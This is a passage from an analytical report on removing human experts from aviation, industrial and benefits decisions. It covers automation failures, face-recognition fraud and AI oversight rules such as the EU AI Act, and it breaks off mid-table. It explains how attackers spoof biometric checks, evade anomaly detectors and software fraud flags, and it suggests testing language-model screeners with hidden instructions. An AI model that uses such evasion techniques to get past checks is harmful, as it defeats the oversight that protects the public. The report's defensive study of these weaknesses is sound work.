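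*pC* > (1 − *p*)*M*

If a collision is 10,000 times as harmful as a manoeuvre, obeying is right as long as at least about one order in 10,000 is genuine, so a hundred false alarms would not justify ignoring the next one. But an attacker can lower *p*, the probability that an order is genuine, by flooding an area with false orders, and can raise *M*, the harm from a manoeuvre, by choosing aircraft close to the ground or to other traffic. If a machine always obeyed, the attacker could also choose when it climbed.

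### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people because an automated function called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor on each aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. It acted when an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

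On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with the electric switches on his control column. He then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after take-off and MCAS again pushed the nose down.

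The pilots could see and feel the aircraft descending, an advantage the operators at Natanz lacked, but they still couldn't reliably correct it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. The false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, and it made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew had several apparent problems to diagnose at once. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the electric trim switches, but it could start again five seconds later.

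Before the Ethiopian flight, pilots had been told to cut the electric power to the stabiliser and turn a wheel by hand. This manual fallback worked only within a limited range of speeds. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

American investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. In its safety tests, the company had simulated an unwanted movement of the stabiliser without the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that the fault would set off. Tests of any AI supervisor or human overseer could have the same flaw if they present a wrong decision without the other effects of the attack or broken sensor behind it.

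Some evidence favours the human crew. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the previous evening, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and that crew cut the power to the trim motor and reached Jakarta. Their maintenance report didn't mention this, so the next crew didn't learn of it. Investigators also found weaknesses in how the accident crews responded. For example, the Ethiopian pilots left the engines near take-off power, which made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. Better pilots might have survived, but a safeguard that depends on an unusually good crew isn't reliable.

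Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ too much. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but it was enough here because switching MCAS off was safe, which may not be true of an autopilot during a landing in fog.

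### Überlingen, where the machine was right

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were flying towards the same point over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the TCAS units on the two aircraft issued coordinated orders to move them apart, telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

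The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction, and one of them pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. But the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction and descended too. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, his conflict warning display was down for maintenance, and controllers in Germany who had seen the danger could not reach him by telephone. He also could not see the TCAS orders. He was neither incompetent nor malicious, but the crew trusted his authority when he had worse information than TCAS. German investigators found that the rules on whether to follow the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

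An aircraft that followed TCAS orders automatically would probably have avoided the Überlingen collision, and some airliners can now do this. After the accident, aviation authorities also required pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Because of this rule, false signals near Washington could make crews abandon a landing. The rule is still a good one, since pilots no longer have to choose between TCAS and the controller, as a crew at Überlingen had to in less than a minute. But it increases what an attacker can gain by deceiving TCAS.

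### Germanwings, where the pilot was the attacker

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. His co-pilot locked the door and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the aircraft down for about ten minutes while the captain tried to break in and the co-pilot did not answer controllers' calls. The Airbus hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

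The co-pilot could crash the aircraft without deceiving any machine, because the autopilot accepted a legitimate command from an authorised user. The terrain warnings could only alert him to a crash he intended. Airlines had installed reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to stop hijackers, but here the door shut out the second expert on board, the one person who might have stopped him.

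People who want to remove experts can fairly cite this case, since training and experience do not make a hostile pilot safer. An interlock that prevented flight into terrain might have saved the aircraft. The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic system that pulls them away from the ground. A similar system on an airliner would need to know the aircraft's position, and an attacker who spoofed that position could steer the aircraft by triggering the system. It would therefore have to take its position from several independent sources. Nobody in the cockpit should be able to switch it off, but pilots then could not stop it if it acted on faulty data, as an automatic system did in the 737 MAX crashes.

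After the crash, EASA recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. In 2016 it let airlines decide whether to keep this rule, based on their own risk assessments. A flight attendant who stands in for an absent pilot can open the door, even if unable to fly the aircraft.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, a smaller step than removing the crew. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

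The study used simulators, a survey of pilots and earlier research, and assumed that the second pilot would be away for about two and a half hours. Its findings on cross-checking are the most relevant to attacks. One pilot working alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake remained until the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this second opinion for every task. They also list a false position from GPS spoofing among the failures that are hardest to detect, because the data looks plausible and no alarm sounds.

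The sleeping pilot may not be able to help quickly in an emergency, since earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. In the simulator, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. According to a 1971 study, pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague beside them has subtly stopped functioning. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a person at detecting the full range of symptoms.

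Although other results were bad for the proposal, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. In that test, however, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Few crews took part, and the manufacturers hadn't shared details of the equipment they were developing. Nobody has therefore shown equal safety with present cockpits, and it is still unknown whether future equipment could achieve it.

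European rules still require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft. EASA says that new cockpit technology must first be shown to bring a benefit on ordinary two-pilot flights, and that any later change would need "a solution to prevent security threats". The proposed reduced-crew operations would regularly leave one pilot alone, as the Germanwings co-pilot was, and a drowsiness monitor wouldn't detect a pilot who was alert and hostile. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency has postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030.

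### Aircraft that land themselves

Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft without a pilot. The FAA approved it in 2020 for a small Piper aircraft, and other light aircraft have since received it. A passenger can press a button to activate it, or it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. The system then chooses an airport, broadcasts its landing plan, lands and stops the engine. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, its first use in a real emergency. The two pilots on board were conscious and chose to leave it in control.

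Autoland is conventional software, not a learned model. It is meant for emergencies in which the alternative may be a crash, so it doesn't have to be as good as a healthy pilot to save lives. It also depends on GPS to find the runway. Suppose one flight in a million needs the system and one in 20 encounters GPS interference. If these are independent, both happen on one flight in 20 million. If the same system flew every landing, one flight in 20 would encounter interference with no pilot on board to find the runway by sight. Its record in emergencies therefore can't show that it could safely replace the crew.

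Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, usually by following radio beams from the airport. The pilots watch the instruments and can abandon the landing. Laboratory attacks on camera-based landing systems suggest that replacing the beams with a learned model would add new weaknesses. However, a camera could also reveal a false signal if its position estimate matched neither GPS nor the beam.

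In November 2025 EASA published its first detailed proposal for rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, partly to bring the sector into line with the EU's AI Act. EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2) and more autonomous systems (Level 3). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, for models trained on fixed datasets, so it would not give manufacturers a way to certify a learned system that replaced the crew. It was a consultation document and was not binding when published.

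Learned models are arriving sooner in air traffic management. In September 2026 the FAA began limited use of SMART near Washington. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, SMART uses predictive AI to analyse about 200 data streams, including flight paths and weather, and recommends routes and schedules. SMART only advises, but 23 members of Congress have asked for an audit, partly because they fear that the system could interfere with controllers' decisions. The audit could also cover what SMART recommends when aircraft report false positions.

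An AI pilot would have to judge messages as well as signals. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that the text systems pilots and controllers use lack adequate authentication, so an attacker could send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. A human pilot who finds a message odd can call the controller by radio. An AI could do the same if its designers gave it a voice link and a rule for when to use it, but ordinary aviation radio doesn't verify the speaker either. Authenticating the text messages would protect both human and AI pilots.

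## Incidents in public administration

Unlike a pilot, who can call the controller about a doubtful message, tax and benefits offices often have to decide whether to trust people their staff will never meet. Many now leave part of that decision to face-comparison software. Criminals have defeated such software for profit, so public administration has direct cases of attacks on an automated decision-maker, which industry and aviation do not.

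### Bought photographs in Shanghai

A Chinese business that buys something needs an official invoice from the seller to support its tax return. An invoice for a sale that never took place is worth money because a business can use it to claim a false expense. The authorities therefore control who may issue invoices. In Shanghai, applicants could prove their identity through face recognition on a government-run platform, so a model did the work of an official who compares a visitor's face with the photo on an identity card.

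South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that a criminal group bought personal data and high-definition photographs on an online black market and used them to pass the system's identity check. The group animated the photographs to make the faces nod, shake, blink and open their mouths, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. Face-recognition systems require such movements to check that a live person is in front of the camera. The group also used phones with hijacked cameras, apparently so that the platform received the prepared video instead of a live picture. Matching the face and checking its movements could not establish that the video came live from a camera.

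A shell company then issued false invoices worth 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post. Biometric Update says that the two people behind the scheme, Wu and Zhou, "netted" this sum, which is less plausible because sellers of false invoices normally earn only a small percentage of the face value. At 2%, for example, the pair would have earned 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. The public lost the tax that the buyers avoided, which would also be well below the value of the invoices.

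The scheme ran for less than two years. Shanghai authorities announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted Wu and Zhou, but Biometric Update mentions no verdict.

A clerk at a counter would have stopped this method, because the applicant would have had to appear in person. The clerk would have needed hardly any expertise. An official who watched the same videos on a screen might have done no better than the software. In-person checks would not have ended the false invoices, because the pair could have paid people to register companies in their own names. But each of those people would have cost money and could have become a witness. Biometric Update reports that online services offered to defeat face checks for 30 to 250 yuan, roughly $5 to $38.

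### One man in 180 claims

During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department hired a private company, ID.me, to verify the identities of people who claimed unemployment benefits. Applicants uploaded an identity document and a selfie, and software compared the faces.

Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey passed facial-recognition checks using fake driving licences from several states and a large, curly orange wig, according to prosecutors quoted in The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*. Frank on Fraud, a blog about financial crime, adds that he wore a wig and beard whatever the age or sex of the person whose identity he had stolen.

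The face comparison itself may have worked perfectly. The check as a whole depended on two matches:

face in the selfie = face on the licence = true owner of the name

Jaklitsch was in both pictures, so the face match was correct, but he had forged the licence. A more accurate face-recognition model would also have accepted him, so California needed a better way to check licences, such as comparing them with the photographs held by the issuing authority.

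Published figures for the fraud differ because investigators kept finding more claims. When prosecutors charged Jaklitsch in early 2022, they knew of at least 78 claims, of which EDD had granted about 68, according to FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig*. The payments totaled around $900,000. By his sentencing in May 2023, investigators had found at least 180 claims, which sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, reported in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. The sentence of six years and nine months also covered a separate business loan fraud.

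EDD granted 68 of the 78 claims (87%) that investigators had traced at the time. This is not the attack success rate against ID.me, because the granted claims had also passed EDD's other checks. The figure also leaves out any untraced claims and any failed attempts at the face check that never became claims.

A clerk might well have questioned a licence that showed Jaklitsch, a bearded man, with an elderly woman's name and date of birth. But a clerk who saw only one application couldn't have known that he appeared in dozens of others. He was caught because he reused phone numbers, a delivery address and the same style of selfie and licence, according to Frank on Fraud. ID.me's investigators identified him and reported him to federal law enforcement. Software is well suited to finding such repeated details, and ID.me acknowledged in January 2022 that it compared new selfies with earlier ones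 to look for fraud. The Justice Department doesn't say whether software or a person first noticed Jaklitsch.

In-person checks by clerks were not a practical alternative to ID.me in California, because millions of people had lost their jobs, offices were closed, and most claims arrived online. The state auditor reported in January 2021 that EDD had paid about $10.4 billion in 2020 on claims that it later considered possibly fraudulent. EDD paid much of that money before the face check began in October. Jaklitsch defeated the check, but his $3.4 million is far less than criminals may have taken without it.

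Similar checks became common. *Identity Verification* (2023), by the American workers' rights group NELP, found that 22 state unemployment agencies used face recognition to compare a claimant's document with a video selfie. Iowa let people who refused or failed the online check send in their documents or bring them to an office. This helps honest claimants whom the software rejects, but it also gives fraudsters a second attempt with a different reviewer, like the appeals that raised the forger's chances in the theory section.

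### Frauds that officials approved

A far larger fraud depended on a corrupt expert. Eric Conn, a lawyer in Kentucky, represented people who claimed disability benefits from the Social Security Administration. David Daugherty was one of the administrative law judges who decided such claims. Between 2004 and 2011, Conn paid Daugherty more than $600,000 in cash to approve claims from over 3,000 of his clients, many of them supported by medical evidence that Conn had fabricated. The approvals committed the government to more than $550 million in lifetime benefits. Daugherty received a four-year prison sentence in 2017.

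The judge assigned Conn's cases to himself, including some that belonged to colleagues, so the honesty of the other judges in his office was no safeguard. He was also easy to spot, because he refused only four of the 1,284 cases he decided in the 2010 financial year. Two employees, Sarah Carver and Jennifer Griffith, reported what was happening to their managers for years, but the managers did little until the *Wall Street Journal* published the figures in 2011. A simple program that counted approvals per judge could have raised the same alarm, although somebody would still have had to act on it.

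A junior worker with the right access can enable benefit fraud. Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Woman Sentenced for CARES Act Unemployment Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports that Kiara Smith, a contractor for Maryland's labour department, let her accomplices use her work laptop to alter and approve false unemployment claims. In May 2026 a judge sentenced her to 42 months in prison and ordered her to repay $3.5 million, about as much as Jaklitsch took from California. Maryland's records would have shown a human approval for each false claim, even though the criminals entered those approvals themselves.

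Honest officials can also be deceived for years. *Unknown Man Sentenced to Prison for Using Identity of Deceased Child* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Idaho, 2026) reports that a man used a dead child's identity for 25 years to obtain government benefits. His real name is still unknown. If his documents carried his own photograph, neither a clerk nor a face check could have exposed him by comparing him with them. Only a link between the child's birth and death records could have done that. As with Jaklitsch, the useful evidence was in another office's files.

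### Michigan removes its reviewers

In the next case, Michigan removed staff from a decision in its unemployment system and later put them back. Nobody attacked the system, so the case allows a comparison of decisions made with and without staff when there is no adversary.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. It used fixed rules, not a learned model. According to press reports, the agency laid off about a third of its staff around the same time. For nearly two years, MiDAS could find a person guilty of fraud, set the penalty and begin collection without anyone reading the file.

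One of its rules spread earnings over time. Employers reported wages by the quarter, which has 13 weeks, and MiDAS sometimes divided the total evenly among them. Suppose a woman earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The system would calculate

$7,800 / 13 = $600 a week

and conclude that she had earned $600 in each week for which she had truthfully reported nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme later made a similar mistake by averaging people's annual income over fortnights, and raised false debts against more than 400,000 people.

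When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for an answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. If the claimant didn't reply, the system recorded fraud. This was an *acts unless vetoed* arrangement in which the accused person held the veto, often without knowing that a decision was pending. The penalty could reach four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

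Claimants sued in 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide cases alone. The state then reviewed the old findings. News reports have quoted several error rates from that review as if they conflicted.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Who had made them | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 22,427, in the first review (2016) | MiDAS alone | 93% |
| 40,195, in the full review (2017) | MiDAS alone | 85% |
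| 22,589, in the full review (2017) | MiDAS with some staff involvement | 44% |
| All 62,784 in the full review | Both | About 70% |

The 93% figure covers some of the cases, and the 85% figure covers all those that MiDAS decided alone. If the first group is included in the second, about 74% of the remaining findings were wrong. The 70% figure also includes cases in which staff took part. All these figures are shares of fraud findings, not of everyone who claimed benefits. Some people whom the state cleared of fraud had still received too much money by mistake.

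Findings in which staff took part were wrong 44% of the time, about half as often as fully automated ones. Human review may not explain the difference, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and staff may have handled those with clearer evidence. An error rate of 44% is also still very high. Staff started from an accusation the system had already made and may have deferred to it, as the radiologists did with wrong advice. The reviewers of 2016 and 2017 corrected many findings using much the same records, but they knew by then that the system was unreliable and that their work was under court scrutiny.

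There seems to be no comparable error rate for the years after staff resumed making these decisions. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

The reinstated reviewers protected people from false accusations but couldn't keep many false claims from draining the fund. When the pandemic came, Michigan relaxed some checks to pay people faster, and the consultancy Deloitte estimated that the state paid about $8.5 billion on probably fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021. The agency also hired contractors to deal with the backlog. One of them, Brandi Hawkins, took bribes to release payments on false claims, and a court sentenced her to 58 months in prison.

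MiDAS based its findings on data from employers, so a hostile person might have been able to trigger an accusation that nobody would read by submitting a false wage report about a former employee. An official who telephoned both sides might have discovered the dispute.

### Screening for food assistance

The American radio programme Marketplace reports that US states are spending millions of dollars on "untested AI systems" that scan applications for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. The systems look for possible mistakes before benefits go out.

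States have a strong financial reason to do this. The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under a law of July 2025, states with high error rates will have to pay between 5% and 15% of it from October 2027. A state that pays out $5 billion a year could owe $750 million if its error rate is above 10%, but would owe nothing if the rate is below 6%. The error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, and most errors are honest mistakes by households or caseworkers.

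In the arrangement that Marketplace describes, the software advises, but elsewhere AI has come closer to writing the decision itself. In 2024, Nevada approved a contract with Google for a system that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, with an official to review each draft. The contract is meant to save time, and a reviewer who reread the whole transcript for every case would defeat that purpose.

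Marketplace doesn't say which tests the SNAP systems lack. States could partly test the systems' accuracy with data they already have, because federal rules require people to review a random sample of SNAP cases. This would measure only average error. To find out how easily an attacker could avoid being flagged, a state would have to hire testers to submit false applications, show them which ones the software flagged, and let them revise and resubmit those. If the software uses a language model to read pay slips and letters, the testers should also try hiding instructions in those documents.

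The consequences of fooling such a system depend on what happens to the applications it doesn't flag. If officials examine only the flagged ones closely, the rest are in effect approved, even though the software is only advisory. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrong, and has time to examine 200 closely. If it chooses at random, it will find about ten of the mistakes. If software picks 200 that include 40 of the mistakes, the office will find four times as many. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but a fraudster who has learned to avoid the flags has no chance of being examined closely, compared with 20% under random selection.

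The office could protect itself by examining 180 flagged applications and 20 chosen at random from the other 820. It would find about four fewer mistakes, but each unflagged application would have a 2.4% chance of a close look. Someone who filed 180 false claims, as Jaklitsch did, would then have a 99% chance that a caseworker examined at least one of them, though the caseworker would still have to recognise it as false. Random checks therefore work best against frauds that depend on many claims. A person who filed a single false claim, even for a very large payment, would probably not be checked.

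### When Britain's benefits website went down

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November 2026 tested whether staff could take over when digital services were unavailable. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*, the department detected it on Thursday 26 November, took services offline as a precaution, and confirmed on Saturday that someone had tried to access its systems without authorisation. People couldn't use the websites for the state pension, Universal Credit and other benefits.

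LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity against the Department for Work and Pensions indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". The government hasn't identified the tools, and International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. If Burnham is right, the attackers used AI to attack ordinary computer systems. No report suggests that anyone deceived a model that decides claims.

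Regular payments continued, more because of the department's payment schedule than because of the emergency staff's work. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, explained that the department clears payments several days in advance, which gave it time, as the water in the tower did at Braham. The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion in total, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*. Some people reported missing money. A student who cares for his mother said that his allowance hadn't arrived and that he had borrowed from friends. The department said it had seen no indication that the attack had caused any delays.

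Staff had to handle anything urgent that didn't happen automatically. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the Department for Work and Pensions told people to report urgent changes by telephone or at a Jobcentre, one of its local offices. It promised not to penalise those who missed appointments or couldn't update their details because of the attack, and to backdate new claims where appropriate. These promises mattered as much as the telephones because they removed many people's reason to call.

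Reports differ on how many staff the department moved to the telephones. Its announcement, quoted in LBC's *DWP deploys extra staff to operate helplines after cyber attack*, says only "extra staff". LBC's report of 30 November and UA.News' *UK Department for Work and Pensions deploys 600 staff after cyberattack*, which relays the BBC, both give 600. Head Topics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack*, a summary of a Daily Mail article, gives "over 1,000" without clearly attributing the figure to a minister. The larger number may be a later total. The best-supported figure is 600 at the start of that week, but it comes from press reports, not an official statement.

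Even 1,000 people would have been a small team for the job. If each call takes 15 minutes, one person can answer 28 in a seven-hour day, and the 600 extra staff could answer 16,800. About 8.4 million people receive Universal Credit. If 1% of them had called on the same day, they would have made 84,000 calls, five times what the extra staff could handle. Baroness Sherlock, a minister, therefore asked the public to call only in an emergency.

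The extra staff also had working computers. UA.News reports that the department had already restored its internal systems while it kept public access closed. If those systems had stayed down, the staff could have reassured callers but might not have been able to look up or change a claim. The test was therefore less demanding than the one at the Ukrainian substations, where crews had to work without their control system.

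The Universal Credit website returned on Wednesday 2 December, but new claimants still had to prove their identity by telephone or in person. That change could help an attacker who found the online identity check difficult, because hurried staff on a busy telephone line might be easier to persuade. There is no report that anyone tried this, although the department warned the public about scammers.

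The department could move hundreds of people at short notice because it still employs tens of thousands who deal with claimants. An agency that had replaced most of its caseworkers with AI would have to find extra staff elsewhere, at a time when it might not trust the AI. Its accounts would show the wages it had saved, but the value of the staff it could no longer call on is harder to estimate. When an MP asked what the attack had cost, the department answered on 3 December that it had made no estimate, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

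## What agencies and regulators advise, and how well the safeguards have been tested

Governments have started to advise and regulate organisations that want AI to do an expert's work. The people who write this guidance know a lot about intrusions and accidents, but much of their advice is informed judgement, and how far it can be relied on depends on the evidence from relevant experiments and incidents.

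### The joint guidance for industrial plants

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight other cyber agencies warn most bluntly about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and that a language model can invent plausible data that operators then act on. Neither reason involves an attacker, but *NRT-Bench* added the risk of attack as a third reason six months later.

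The agencies are less strict about other kinds of AI. They advise plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest bringing in a person when the system crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. This doesn't rule out a learned valve controller like the one at Yokkaichi, but the controller would sometimes have to wait for a person.

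Plants should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform before they switch. At Yokkaichi, manual operation would be the only fallback. The agencies therefore want operators to keep their manual skills and to know what to do when the AI's output is wrong. They also claim that human oversight keeps people trained. That may be true of operators who still make decisions with the AI's advice, but Bainbridge argued that watching a machine is poor training for running the plant.

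The agencies write that as a plant gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints (fixed values such as a maximum pressure) to anomaly detection. This could weaken the plant's defences, because an attacker can evade a detector, as the water-plant experiments showed. A detector can catch faults that no single limit would reveal, but a plant that adds one should keep the fixed limits too.

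The agencies' guidance is voluntary and cites three sources: a blog post about network access, a presentation on functional safety and a tutorial on language-model settings. None of them reports a test of AI in a plant or an attack on one. The agencies see intrusions that companies never make public, so they may have better evidence than they cite, but outsiders can't check it. Several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the guidance.

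NSA (2025) advises plants to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The full guidance says they should first consider whether an established technology would do the job.

Human oversight cannot help with decisions that take milliseconds. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose matching the oversight to the task. They would let AI balance the load on an electricity grid without human approval for each step, if separate safeguards keep the grid safe. They would require human approval to restore service after a failure, when mistakes could do great harm and a person has time to think. This seems more workable than one rule for every kind of active control, although the paper is an argument and includes no experiments.

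### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's 2024 AI Act makes some of this advice mandatory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The last requirement assumes a safe state exists. Operators can take back control of a distillation column, but stopping a benefits system may leave people without money for food.

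The AI Act also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law's division of responsibility between a system's provider and the organisation using it doesn't match the causes of this bias. For example, the provider designs the screen, but the employer sets the workload and decides what happens to an official who wrongly overrules the machine. Awareness may not achieve much, since warnings have had mixed results in experiments.

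Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The rule doesn't cover checks that only confirm a claimed identity, such as the one Jaklitsch passed while wearing a wig.

The original text of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as copied in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, adversarial inputs and other attacks on models. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and tell users what to expect. But the article doesn't specify how skilled a test attacker should be, how many attempts they should get or what attack success rate is acceptable. A provider could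 report a low success rate for attacks copied from the internet, even though the experiments on language models showed that such tests are poor at predicting how well a system resists an attacker who adapts. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks that would help. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

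None of these duties applies yet, because an EU amending regulation postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as utilities and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installed an AI safety component in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements. Retraining the model could end the exemption if regulators treat it as a significant design change.

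The amendment also moved machinery into the same group as aircraft, where each sector's own rules will eventually include similar requirements. Chemical production isn't among the listed utilities, so a European version of the Yokkaichi controller might not have to meet any of the high-risk duties.

### Advice and practice

In a survey of American state and territorial chief information officers, 82% reported daily use of generative AI, and most of their organisations had moved beyond early testing. AI ranked first among their policy and technology priorities for 2026. Help Net Security reports these results alongside advice to give AI tools as little access as possible and to require human approval before they run code or act on sensitive data. The figures measure adoption, so they don't show how many offices follow that advice. They also don't separate employees who use AI to summarise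 an email from those who let it assess a claim.

Inspections suggest that American water utilities are less well prepared than their recovery in July 2026 might imply. In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan. Some had never changed default passwords. The requirements cover only systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the system in a town the size of Braham doesn't have to meet them.

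These inspections mainly checked whether utilities had complete documents. Staff may know how to run a pump even if the plan is missing a page, or they may never have read a plan that is complete. To measure readiness, an inspector would have to cut off the automatic controls and time the staff as they took over.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, criticised the reliance on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe it and argued that they require people to do things that, according to research, people can't do reliably, particularly judging when an algorithm is wrong.

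Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless. An agency might reject a flawed system if nobody were supervising it, but the promise of a human reviewer makes the same system seem acceptable. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

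Of Michigan's fraud findings in which staff took part, 44% were still wrong, which fits Green's argument. An attacker makes such errors more likely by choosing the cases that the reviewer is least able to judge.

Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan.

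The best argument for keeping human oversight is that it involves more than judging individual outputs. Staff at the Ukrainian substations could close the breakers without recognising a manipulated command. The pilots with false instrument readings did recognise the problem, because they had other evidence that the attacker hadn't altered. Two employees reported the corrupt disability judge. Abolishing oversight because people judge outputs poorly could remove them from tasks they do well. Organisations can also plan for reviewers' weaknesses. In 2023, Johann Laux argued for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers, too, may be incompetent or have bad incentives.

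Defenders of the AI Act can add that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system *effectively*. A regulator could treat an overseer who misses most planted errors as evidence that the provider has broken the law. On that reading, the article comes close to what Green wants. Green would still wait for evidence, whereas his opponents would accept imperfect oversight in the meantime if the alternative is worse. For critical operations Green's position seems stronger, because a test with 20 planted errors is a small burden compared with a single serious failure. But the existing human process should face the same test, which it may never have done.

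### Eight safeguards

If experts can't supply every check, an organisation can try to get some in other ways. The table relates eight safeguards to the five things experts supposedly contribute.

| Safeguard | Human contribution that it keeps or replaces | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Refusing or escalating | Radiologists who received wrong advice, without an attacker |
| Expert audit of random samples | Noticing what makes no sense | Routine sampling of benefit cases, without an attacker |
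| Interlocks | Refusing | Intrusions at real plants |
| Independent sensors | Checking another source | Pilots with false signals in a simulator |
| Physics-based checks | Noticing what makes no sense | Calculations for one water tank |
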